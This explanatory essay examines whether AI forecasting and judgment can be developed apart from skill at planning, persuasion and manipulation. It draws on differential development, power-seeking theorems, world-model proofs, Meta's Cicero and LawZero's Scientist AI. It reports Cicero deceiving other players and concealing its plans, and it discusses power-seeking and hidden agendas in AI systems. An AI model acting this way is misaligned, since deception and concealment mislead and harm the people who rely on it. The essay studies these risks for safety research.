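# Whether AI can be trained for good judgment without also gaining skill at planning, persuasion and manipulation

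## What good judgment and cunning mean for an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system, today usually a large language model, that people consult before making a decision. Its judgment-improving capabilities, such as forecasting, moral reasoning and tracing consequences, help a person see what is true, likely or right before deciding. Its power-amplifying capabilities, such as planning, persuasion and strategic manipulation, help a person get what they want, whatever it is. "Cunning" here means skill at those three things in the service of any goal. Some researchers want AI that improves judgment to arrive before AI that amplifies power. That order would be hard to achieve if both depend on the same underlying abilities, because training a model to judge well would also train it to scheme well.

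Suppose a minister in a country at war receives an enemy offer of a ninety-day truce and a prisoner exchange. The enemy wants to keep the border district it holds while talks go on. The minister has a week to reply, needs parliament's approval, and has a cabinet rival who has staked a career on fighting to the end. The minister asks an AI adviser whether to accept.

Much of the adviser's work requires judgment. It has to estimate how likely the truce is to last the ninety days and whether the enemy would use the pause to rearm. It also has to consider who bears the cost of leaving the district under occupation, and whether the return of the prisoners justifies that cost. But the minister also has to win a vote, and helping with that takes cunning. The adviser might work out what each wavering member of parliament wants, suggest holding the vote while the rival is abroad, or draft a speech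 that leaves out the one intelligence estimate that weakens the minister's case. Of these, only the speech is plainly dishonest. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their reasoning, whereas persuasion by accurate evidence and argument is an ordinary part of politics. Skill at either counts as cunning, because both can serve a bad goal as readily as a good one.

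Good judgment and cunning require some of the same work. To estimate whether the truce will hold, the adviser needs a world model, which is whatever in a system lets it predict what will follow from a situation or an action. It has to predict how the enemy's generals would react to each possible reply. A system that can do this can presumably also predict how the rival and the waverers would react.

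### How developers train and test an adviser

A capability is something a model can do when it tries or is asked, and a propensity is something it tends to do when it could do otherwise. An adviser that could write a misleading speech but reliably declines has the capability without the propensity. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign, lists capabilities and propensities separately. Manipulation is on both lists, as a capability beside persuasion and deception, and as a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Because a refusal proves little about what a model can do, signatories promise to give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards.

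The same code lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" as a single entry among the capabilities that might give rise to large-scale risks. The drafters offer no evidence that these abilities go together in models, so the grouping shows only how regulators think about them. It is still awkward for anyone who wants to promote forecasting as a safety measure.

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it gets the text wrong. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples or rewards. Training with rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, and the algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn a higher reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over a hundred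 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. This matters for the minister's adviser because pretraining text mixes diplomatic history with swindlers' memoirs, and although developers can filter that text, post-training gives them much finer control over which skills the model practises.

Forecasting provides a reward that is easy to compute. An adviser is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so about 80% of the truces it gives an 80% chance of holding do hold. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the adviser gives a truce an 80% chance of holding, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the truce holds and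 (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it collapses. If eight of ten such truces hold, its average score is 0.16. Forecasting 100% for all ten would score 0.20, and forecasting 50% for all ten would score 0.25.

Much of what the minister needs to know, such as whether it is right to leave a district under occupation, has no such answer key. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) that forecasting tools can improve without severe problems of this kind, but that people are poor judges of whether conceptual reasoning clarifies anything or merely satisfies them. A developer who rewards answers that people find helpful could easily end up training for persuasiveness. So an attempt to train judgment might produce cunning because the reward was badly chosen, even if the two abilities were otherwise unrelated.

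### Differential development

Trying to give AI good judgment before cunning is a case of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily slowing technology overall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the original version in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could have some influence on how fast and in what order technologies arrive, so that vaccines could come before biological weapons, for example. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), extended the principle to knowledge in general and called it "differential intellectual progress". Applied to AI, it means that work on safety should outpace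 work on capability. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), applied the idea to ordinary innovation policy. They proposed that governments and funders consider delaying technologies that raise a risk and advancing ones that defend against that risk, make the risky technology safer or replace it. This works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and shift its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

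William MacAskill of Forethought applies the idea to particular AI abilities in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026). He proposes tight limits on AI that can automate AI research, and grants, prizes and purchase commitments for what he calls "artificial wisdom". He lists forecasting first under this heading, followed by policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help in finding agreements, and rapid education. So he would subsidise forecasting, which European regulators list as a possible source of danger. Both views may be right, because a minister who can foresee the enemy's next move is better informed and more powerful.

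In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought argued that when AI is advancing fast, even a lead of a few months could decide whether an ability that reduces a risk arrives before the one that creates it. But in his original paper, Bostrom held that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security unless they strengthen a responsible country against its enemies. If reading an enemy's intentions and outmaneuvering a rival are the same ability, then "artificial wisdom" is neutral in this sense, and developing it sooner would improve security only if a responsible country got the advantage.

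### Finnveden's three contrasts

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), an essay on how people and institutions form beliefs, Lukas Finnveden tries to specify which AI capabilities should develop ahead of others. He draws three contrasts, but none quite matches the distinction between judgment and cunning.

Finnveden begins with persuasion, and compares skill at persuading people of true things with skill at persuading them of anything. In the minister's case, the question is how much more easily the adviser can convince the cabinet that the truce will hold if it really will than if it won't. Finnveden cites a test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. That is encouraging, but this kind of gap can stay wide while skill at persuading people of falsehoods also grows, and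 the rival in the cabinet would care about that skill.

He also contrasts understanding the world with building new technologies. His examples of understanding are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and his examples of building are coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that understanding should come first, because he fears accidents and misuse of new technology. He also gives reasons for thinking that developers can speed up understanding on its own, one of which is that building has clearer feedback. But nearly everything the minister handles counts as understanding in this sense, including the cunning parts. A scheme to split the enemy's coalition, for example, is geopolitical strategy. A developer could therefore succeed completely at favouring understanding over building and still produce an AI that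 is excellent at scheming.

The remaining contrast is between knowledge that developers can direct toward their own goals and knowledge that an AI can use for its own. Finnveden imagines developers who train an AI to predict the stock market. The AI might form powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only projected prices. The ceasefire adviser could likewise print "70%" without revealing what it has inferred about the enemy's intentions. The obvious danger is that an AI uses what it knows against people who do not know it. Finnveden also sees a problem that would remain even if no AI ever did this. People could use an AI's full abilities for goals that are easy to measure but not for others, and it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true.

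### What "wise" means

Some of the disagreement over whether judgment and cunning can be separated is about what "wise" means. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a research organisation concerned with the future of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". He describes a plan as smart but not wise if each clever step follows well from the one before, but the planner has lost sight of the purpose and the plan as a whole ends up working against it. The minister could make this mistake by promising the waverers so much for their votes that nobody can enforce the truce afterwards.

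On this definition, wisdom already includes planning. To catch the minister's mistake, an adviser has to follow a long plan, see where it leads and compare the result with the original aim, and these abilities are much of what it needs to make good plans of its own. Cotton-Barratt partly agrees. To the objection that this is "all just AI capabilities work" he answers "Maybe!", and adds that at any given level of general smartness the capacity for wisdom could keep up or lag behind. He offers this as a hunch and asks entrants to analyse it. The claim is also modest, since it concerns how fast wisdom improves and leaves open whether wisdom differs from smartness.

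*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* (2024), one of the prize-winning essays, rejects the definition. The essayist thinks it suggests generals, logistics experts and central planners, who reason methodically toward whatever objective they have chosen, and that it makes wisdom hard to tell from good thinking in general. The essay instead defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". A wise person in this sense draws on long experience to form a view of a new case quickly, and often cannot explain how.

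The essayist therefore does not want early advanced AI to be wise, because intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, and people would have to take them on faith from a system they have no strong reason to trust. The essay recommends a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, which would work out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps that people can check, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody can verify. The first would give the minister a chain of premises about the truce, any of which the minister could dispute, while the second would give only a verdict.

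Preferring checkable reasoning is sensible, but it does not get rid of cunning. The essayist's generals reason carefully toward a chosen objective, so an AI that was better at this would presumably be a better planner. Checking helps only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, which the essay treats as a goal for training, not as something models already do. Intuition can serve cunning too. The essay illustrates intuition with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It combines a network that picks out promising moves at a glance, which the essayist likens to wisdom, with search, which means generating many options and picking the one that scores best. AlphaGo's search explores how the game might continue after each move. Both parts are there to win the game, so the network's intuition is for beating an opponent.

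Other entrants defined wisdom differently. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) summarises an essay that ties wisdom to "amortised optimisation", roughly the use of answers distilled from past experience instead of working each one out afresh. According to that summary, good strategic planning often relies on amortised optimisation, so wisdom in this sense would also help with planning. Chris Leong, who has argued for a "wisdom explosion", replied to the essay against wise AI that his own position was the exact opposite. None of these definitions fully separates wisdom from planning.

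### Four senses of "separable"

People who ask whether good judgment can be separated from cunning may be asking any of four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

They may be asking whether the abilities are distinct inside the model. If so, the mechanism that estimates the truce's chances is different from the one that works out how to beat the rival, and a developer could strengthen one without changing the other. Test scores can provide evidence on this, since distinct abilities need not rise and fall together from model to model. Researchers can also train a model on one skill and check whether another changes.

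A weaker claim is that the abilities can progress at different rates. Sprinters and long jumpers both need fast legs, but a coach can improve an athlete in one event before the other. Differential development requires only this, as long as the lead lasts long enough to be useful. A minister would benefit a good deal from getting trustworthy odds on truces two years before anyone has an AI that is superb at scheming, but hardly at all from getting them two weeks before.

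Others may have in mind a developer who removes the skill at manipulation from a capable model and hopes that its forecasting ability survives. The removal also has to last once other people have the model. One risk MacAskill lists for his own proposal is that third parties might fine-tune permitted models (train them a little further) until they have the prohibited abilities.

Two advisers may both know how to trick the waverers, but one does it when the minister asks and the other declines. Ministers already accept this ability in human advisers, since anyone clever enough to be worth consulting is clever enough to deceive. Two such AI advisers would differ only in their propensities, and anyone who can retrain a model may be able to change those.

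## How accurate prediction becomes planning

Suppose the minister's adviser can forecast the results of each possible reply to the enemy. Someone could turn it into a planner by adding only a goal and a loop. The goal is a rule that scores every outcome, which decision theorists call a utility function and write as U. For each possible reply, the loop uses the adviser's forecast of how likely each outcome is to calculate an average score, weighted by probability. It then picks the reply with the highest average. In symbols, it chooses the action a that maximises E[U | a], the expected value of U given a.

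The same forecaster can serve different goals. The loop may recommend accepting the truce if U counts lives saved over the ninety days, but holding the vote while the rival is abroad if U counts the minister's remaining years in office. The loop is a few lines of code, and anyone who can query a forecaster enough times can write it, so some researchers want designs that withhold the goal or the loop.

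In an idealised case it is easy to work out how much a planner gains from better forecasts. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any real adviser. Say there are n possible replies, and their true values to the user follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The adviser's forecasts correlate with those true values at ρ, where 0 means useless and 1 means perfect. If a reply's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, its true value will be, on average, only ρ·z·σ above the average value, because part of what made the forecast high was error. For the reply with the top forecast, z is on average the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with picking a reply at random, then:

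expected gain = ρ · σ · E[max of n standard normals]

With 100 replies, the last factor is about 2.51, so raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the gain from about 1.25σ to about 2.0σ. If an adviser stays at ρ = 0.5 but considers 10,000 replies instead of 100, its gain rises only to about 1.93σ, so searching a hundred times as many replies helps slightly less than raising ρ to 0.8.

The formula holds whatever the user values, but ρ can differ from goal to goal. Training an adviser on the history of truces may raise ρ for questions about truces but leave it low for questions about how a cabinet rival reacts to a leak. So the argument against separability also has to assume that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, and that assumption has to be tested on real models because it can't be derived from the formula.

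### Why better information serves any goal

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result about two sources of information, such as an intelligence report and the same report heard over a crackling telephone line. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem as three conditions, and if any one holds, so do the other two. The first is that one source is a noisy version of the other. The second is that every strategy available with the noisy source is also available with the clear one. The third is that every decision-maker who reasons by the rules of probability does at least as well with the clear source, whatever their prior beliefs and goals. Noise never helps, because anyone with the clear report could add the crackle themselves.

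A warlord and a peacemaker will both do at least as well with a clearer report, whatever they are trying to achieve. Better forecasting therefore increases people's power as well as improving their judgment. This is a problem for the hope of separating judgment from cunning.

Still, the theorem allows a developer to help some goals more than others. It guarantees only that the clearer source is no worse, and a perfect forecast of next year's harvest may be worthless to someone plotting against a cabinet colleague. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) also points out that Blackwell's ranking is incomplete, because in many pairs of sources neither is a noisy version of the other. One such pair is a report on the enemy's fuel stocks and a report on what each member of parliament secretly wants. A developer could improve the first without improving the second. The theorem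 does rule out making a single report clearer for good users only.

It also applies only to someone deciding alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have agreed to share a risk. If an enemy is about to shell one of two border towns and neither town knows which, both would gladly agree to split the cost of rebuilding. But if a reliable forecast reveals the target before they agree, the safe town has no reason to sign, and both lose the insurance they would have wanted. Information can also hurt the person who has it, since others may refuse to trade with someone they know is better informed.

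In these cases the harm comes from how other people react to the information. If the minister gets a better forecast and nobody else finds out, the others behave as they would have anyway, and Blackwell's result applies again. The exception therefore gives us good reason to worry about publishing forecasts, but little reassurance about cunning, because people usually practise it in private.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power itself in terms of many goals. They treat the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best possible plan earns starting from state s, when each further step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Power is then roughly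 the average of this optimal value across many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

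Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The theorem concerns optimal plans, but a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that real systems learn.

An optimal plan already accounts for where every action leads, so power in this sense depends only on where the agent stands. A real minister doesn't know where every action leads. In the example with two places, a minister with perfect foresight averages 2/3, but one who can't tell which door leads to which place has to guess, and averages 1/2, the same as in the dead end. Turner and colleagues don't go this far, but it follows from their numbers that options give power only to someone who can tell them apart, for instance by forecasting where each one leads.

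### Planners contain predictors

The link also runs in the other direction. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. "World model" has many meanings in AI research, from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, to mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a limit on how wrong the estimate can be.

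They assume a simple world with finitely many states, where the agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for choosing actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate.

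Given such an agent, anyone who can watch its choices can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time and an agent has a failure rate of 10%, the error in the agent's model of the world is at most about 0.075 when it can handle goals of depth 101. At depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.024. So an agent that can handle longer plans must have a more accurate model of the world, even if it often fails.

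The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that sending a courier by the mountain road works 70% of the time. The tester gives the agent the goal of sending the courier ten times and having either at most r trips succeed or more than r succeed, and the agent must show which outcome it has chosen by its first action. A capable agent bets on "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7, the median number of successes. From that switch, the tester can infer that the probability is roughly between 7/11 and 8/11, or 64% and 73%, without looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability.

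The theorem does not apply to very short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A courier who always takes the better of two roads may have no idea whether that road is safe nine times in ten or one time in ten.

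To test whether the result holds when its assumptions fail, the researchers trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for the theory, although a world of 20 states is far simpler than a government cabinet.

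Later work relaxes the theorem's assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows it to choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see which state they are in. However, the goals in that proof refer to the true states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without detecting that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without modeling the underlying world.

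None of this shows what goes on inside the agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but they explicitly say this does not establish that the agent plans with one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly points out that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal models leaves open whether the agent represents the model at all.

This direction is the less worrying one for someone who hopes to build judgment first. It means that any broadly capable planner must predict well, which still allows for good predictors that do not plan. Richens and colleagues add that an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience. But working it out can take a great deal of computation. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly how any move will change the board but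 still plays badly, because planning takes much more than predicting one step ahead. The minister, however, wants to know how the truce will end, not only what the enemy will say tomorrow, and a forecaster that can answer the longer question has already done much of what a planner must do.

### Cicero

In 2022, Meta built Cicero, a system that combined prediction and planning in this way. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises that nothing enforces, and then all move at once. The system is old by AI standards, but its design is unusually well documented and its parts are easy to tell apart.

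As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Cicero first predicted what every other player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. It then chose the action that scored highest on this sum:

value of the action against the predicted moves + λ · log(probability of the action in human play)

The value came from a model trained by having the system play against itself. The probability came from a model that imitated human players and took the conversation into account. The designers set λ to 0.003, so Cicero's choices depended mostly on what would win and only slightly on what a human would do. Apart from this small correction, the sum combines the same forecaster, goal and loop that would turn the minister's adviser into a schemer.

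Cicero also needed planning to predict well. A model that only imitated human moves was brittle, because it could pick up accidental correlations between what players wrote and what they did. So the designers had Cicero predict each player's moves by assuming that the player was trying to gain while staying fairly close to how humans usually play. Because people plan, predicting them well meant working out which plans would suit them. The minister's adviser would have to do the same to forecast whether the enemy will keep the truce.

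Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 opponents who did not know they were playing a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero's designers also tried to make it honest. They trained its language model on messages paired with the moves each message implied, and learned that pairing only from exchanges in which players did not seem to be lying about their moves. During play, the model generated messages to fit the move Cicero had planned for that turn. A filter then removed messages that did not match the plan, although it caught only 65% of them in a test. Bakhtin and colleagues described the result as "largely honest and helpful".

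Another filter had the opposite effect. To stop Cicero from giving away its attacks, the designers had it estimate how players would respond to each possible message and drop any message that lowered the value of its own plan. This is a mild kind of concealment that careful human negotiators also use, but it means Cicero chose what to tell people partly by how their reactions would affect its plan.

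Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, later went through the game records and found plain deception. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, after its servers had been down for ten minutes, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

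The design suggests how this could happen. The honesty measures tied Cicero's words to its move for the current turn. Its intentions for later turns came from the model of human play, and human Diplomacy players lie. It also recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and no rule bound it to earlier promises. So each message could match Cicero's plan at the time while the conversation as a whole deceived England. The remark about the girlfriend looks more like imitated human small talk than a product of the planner.

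Cicero's strength did not come from deception, though. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with human players, in which copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. Cicero won 20 games, compared with the roughly 14 expected if it and the humans were equally skilled. It broke a commitment to a human in 0.76% of its messages, while humans did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to each other. These rates are rough because only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real. Cicero was also less persuasive than humans. Its suggestions changed a human's planned move in 10.9% of attempts, compared with 21.1% for suggestions between humans.

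In another 180 games, the researchers had copies of Cicero with different communication abilities play each other. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, compared with 2.8 for playing as France instead of Russia. The true effect of communication could easily have been zero.

Prediction and search gave Cicero superhuman planning, but not persuasion to match. It considered other players' moves for the current turn, but not how its words might affect a relationship over the whole game. Its language model was also tiny by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, so its weakness at persuasion is little evidence about today's models. Cicero does show that a system's skill at planning can be very different from its skill at persuasion, so a developer who worries about cunning should measure the two separately.

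### Where the step from forecasting to planning can fail

The formula E[U | a] is ambiguous. It can refer to what follows when people are seen to take an action, or to what would follow if someone took it on the adviser's recommendation. Suppose that in half of past wars the enemy was exhausted when it offered a truce. Truces with exhausted enemies held 80% of the time, and other truces held 20% of the time. Leaders had good spies, so they accepted 90% of the offers from exhausted enemies but only 10% of the others. Among the truces that leaders accepted, 74% held. An adviser that had learned from this record would be perfectly calibrated if it predicted 74% for accepted truces. But if a minister without spies accepts because of that prediction, the truce has only a 50% chance of holding, since this minister's acceptance is not a sign that the enemy is exhausted.

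A planner needs the 50%, which is the effect of an intervention. A developer could therefore get a system that plans badly by training it to forecast events that nobody is trying to influence. But an honest adviser also needs the 50% to trace the consequences of accepting the truce, so this training would limit useful advice as well as scheming. Nayebi finds a similar division in what an observer can recover from a capable agent's behaviour. The observer can recover the effects of interventions, but generally not counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the minister had refused a truce that in fact collapsed.

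Someone also has to think of a good option before a forecaster can score it. The rules of Diplomacy define the legal moves, but a minister has no such list, and the reply that would split the enemy's coalition may not occur to anyone. This problem affects σ in the formula for expected gain. If the adviser proposes a hundred variations on the same timid letter, the spread of their values might be half as large as for the full range of replies. A forecaster with ρ = 0.8 would then gain about 1.0σ, where σ is the original spread, which is less than a forecaster with ρ = 0.5 would gain from the full range. Cunning therefore also requires skill at inventing schemes, which forecasting questions do not train. But a language model can easily write a hundred different proposals, so a developer can rely on this gap only if those proposals are unimaginative.

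Long plans are harder because errors add up. If each step of a scheme works 95% of the time, a twenty-step scheme works only 36% of the time. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a simple class of agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, there is some deep enough goal on which it does far worse than the best possible agent. An AI could therefore be good enough to advise on a single decision while it is still poor at carrying a plot through to the end, and differential development needs an interval of this sort.

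Better forecasting could shorten that interval, though. A plan falls below an even chance of success after about 13 steps if each step is 95% reliable, and after about 69 if each is 99% reliable. An improvement that looks small for a single decision can therefore make plans five times as long feasible. A planner can also forecast again after every step and adjust, as Cicero did. Lu and colleagues show that an agent does not need an accurate model of everything, since success often depends on a few bottlenecks. The bottleneck in the minister's plan may be a single wavering member of parliament, and if the adviser predicts that person well, the plan can still work even if it is wrong about most of the others.

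## AI systems built to predict and not to act

A forecaster becomes a planner once someone gives it a goal and a loop that scores possible actions against that goal. So one way to get good judgment without skill at planning, persuasion and manipulation might be to build a system that has no goals and only estimates probabilities. The most developed plan for such a system is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as an alternative to the autonomous agents that leading AI companies are building.

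The case for AI systems that only predict starts from the fact that you can understand an agent without being one. An epidemiologist can forecast how a virus will spread without wanting it to spread, and a historian can explain how a tyrant took power without admiring him. Bengio and colleagues think today's models pick up goals from the way developers train them. Pretraining trains a model to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them. Post-training then rewards it for answers that people approve of. A system trained only to explain its data would not be trained to imitate people or to give answers they approve of.

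### The parts of a Scientist AI

According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. A brilliant person who is completely paralysed, for example, cannot change anything. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and the only action it can take is to report a probability. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort photographs by matching its data has no such preference, but it would gain one if its designers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

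The design has two components. The first is a world model, which here means a system that generates theories about what causes what, written as statements that people can read. It weights the theories by the rules of probability, so a theory counts for more if it is simple and if it makes the observed data likely. Suppose the minister's adviser starts by giving equal weight to two theories about the truce offer, that the enemy is exhausted and that it is buying time. Then a report of fuel shortages arrives. Such a report is three times as likely if the enemy is exhausted as if it is buying time, so the weights become 75% and 25%.

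The second component is an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the theories. If truces again hold 80% of the time with exhausted enemies and 20% with others, it calculates a 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% chance that this one will hold. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 80%, so averaging guards against overconfidence. Real questions involve far too many theories to average exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate the answer, partly from synthetic examples that the world model generates.

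Several other features should keep the system from developing goals, including how it treats the text it learns from. If an enemy government's spokesman announces that his government wants peace, the training data records only that he said so. The system has to infer from everything else it has read how likely it is that the government really wants peace. It therefore learns to explain why he made the statement, rather than to predict his next words as an ordinary language model does.

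The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-running plan, and the same question always gets the same answer. Each question should have exactly one correct answer, because a system that could choose among equally good answers could use that choice to steer events. The design therefore rejects questions with contradictory premises, for which the rules of probability allow any answer.

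Bengio and colleagues also argue that the preference for simple theories makes hidden agendas less likely. If adding an agenda to a theory takes 10 extra bits, the theory's initial weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They concede that this threat needs more research. The penalty is part of the ideal calculation, and it is unclear how well a neural network that only approximates that calculation would reproduce it.

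### The safety argument

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal argument for its safety. The argument depends mainly on a property called consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards or selects a version of the system because of the effects of its answers. A developer who tried ten versions on the public and kept the one with the best results would break this rule. A developer may record what happened after an answer, but may use that record only as ordinary data for a later training run.

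Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The definition of R starts with a vast number of hypothetical predictors, generated at random and grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Some fraction of each group would cause serious harm, and R is the largest such fraction. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the harmful fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

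The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. One example is a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That number shouldn't reassure anyone much. Bengio and colleagues say that it is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence. In practice, mistakes by one neural network tend to have common causes. If the predictor assigned the wrong meaning to a slang term for self-harm, it could make the same mistake with all 100 users. The proof is simple algebra once you assume that C is limited, so the dispute is about the sizes of C and R, which nobody can compute directly. Researchers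 could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The theorem is also about hidden goals and does not cover honest mistakes, which need no coordination. An accurate predictor may still be dangerous if its data contains too little information about some hazard, because its risk estimate would match the data and still be too low.

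LawZero has published much more theory than engineering. Bengio and colleagues describe what the system for sorting claims from facts must do, but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no results. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models read a particular sentence, and the models could easily identify the sentence. This is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI.

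LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. For now, the claim that a highly capable predictor can be free of goals is supported by argument alone.

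### Oracles and tools

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than LawZero. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called such a system an oracle and considered how to confine it and control its goals. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If it has goals of its own, it can pursue them through its answers, because people act on what it tells them. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI so that it never develops preferences, whereas the older proposals mostly asked how to contain a superintelligence that had already been built.

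Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on AI risk. He distinguished agents from tools and gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the route and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, showing people its plan and the likely results and leaving the decision to them.

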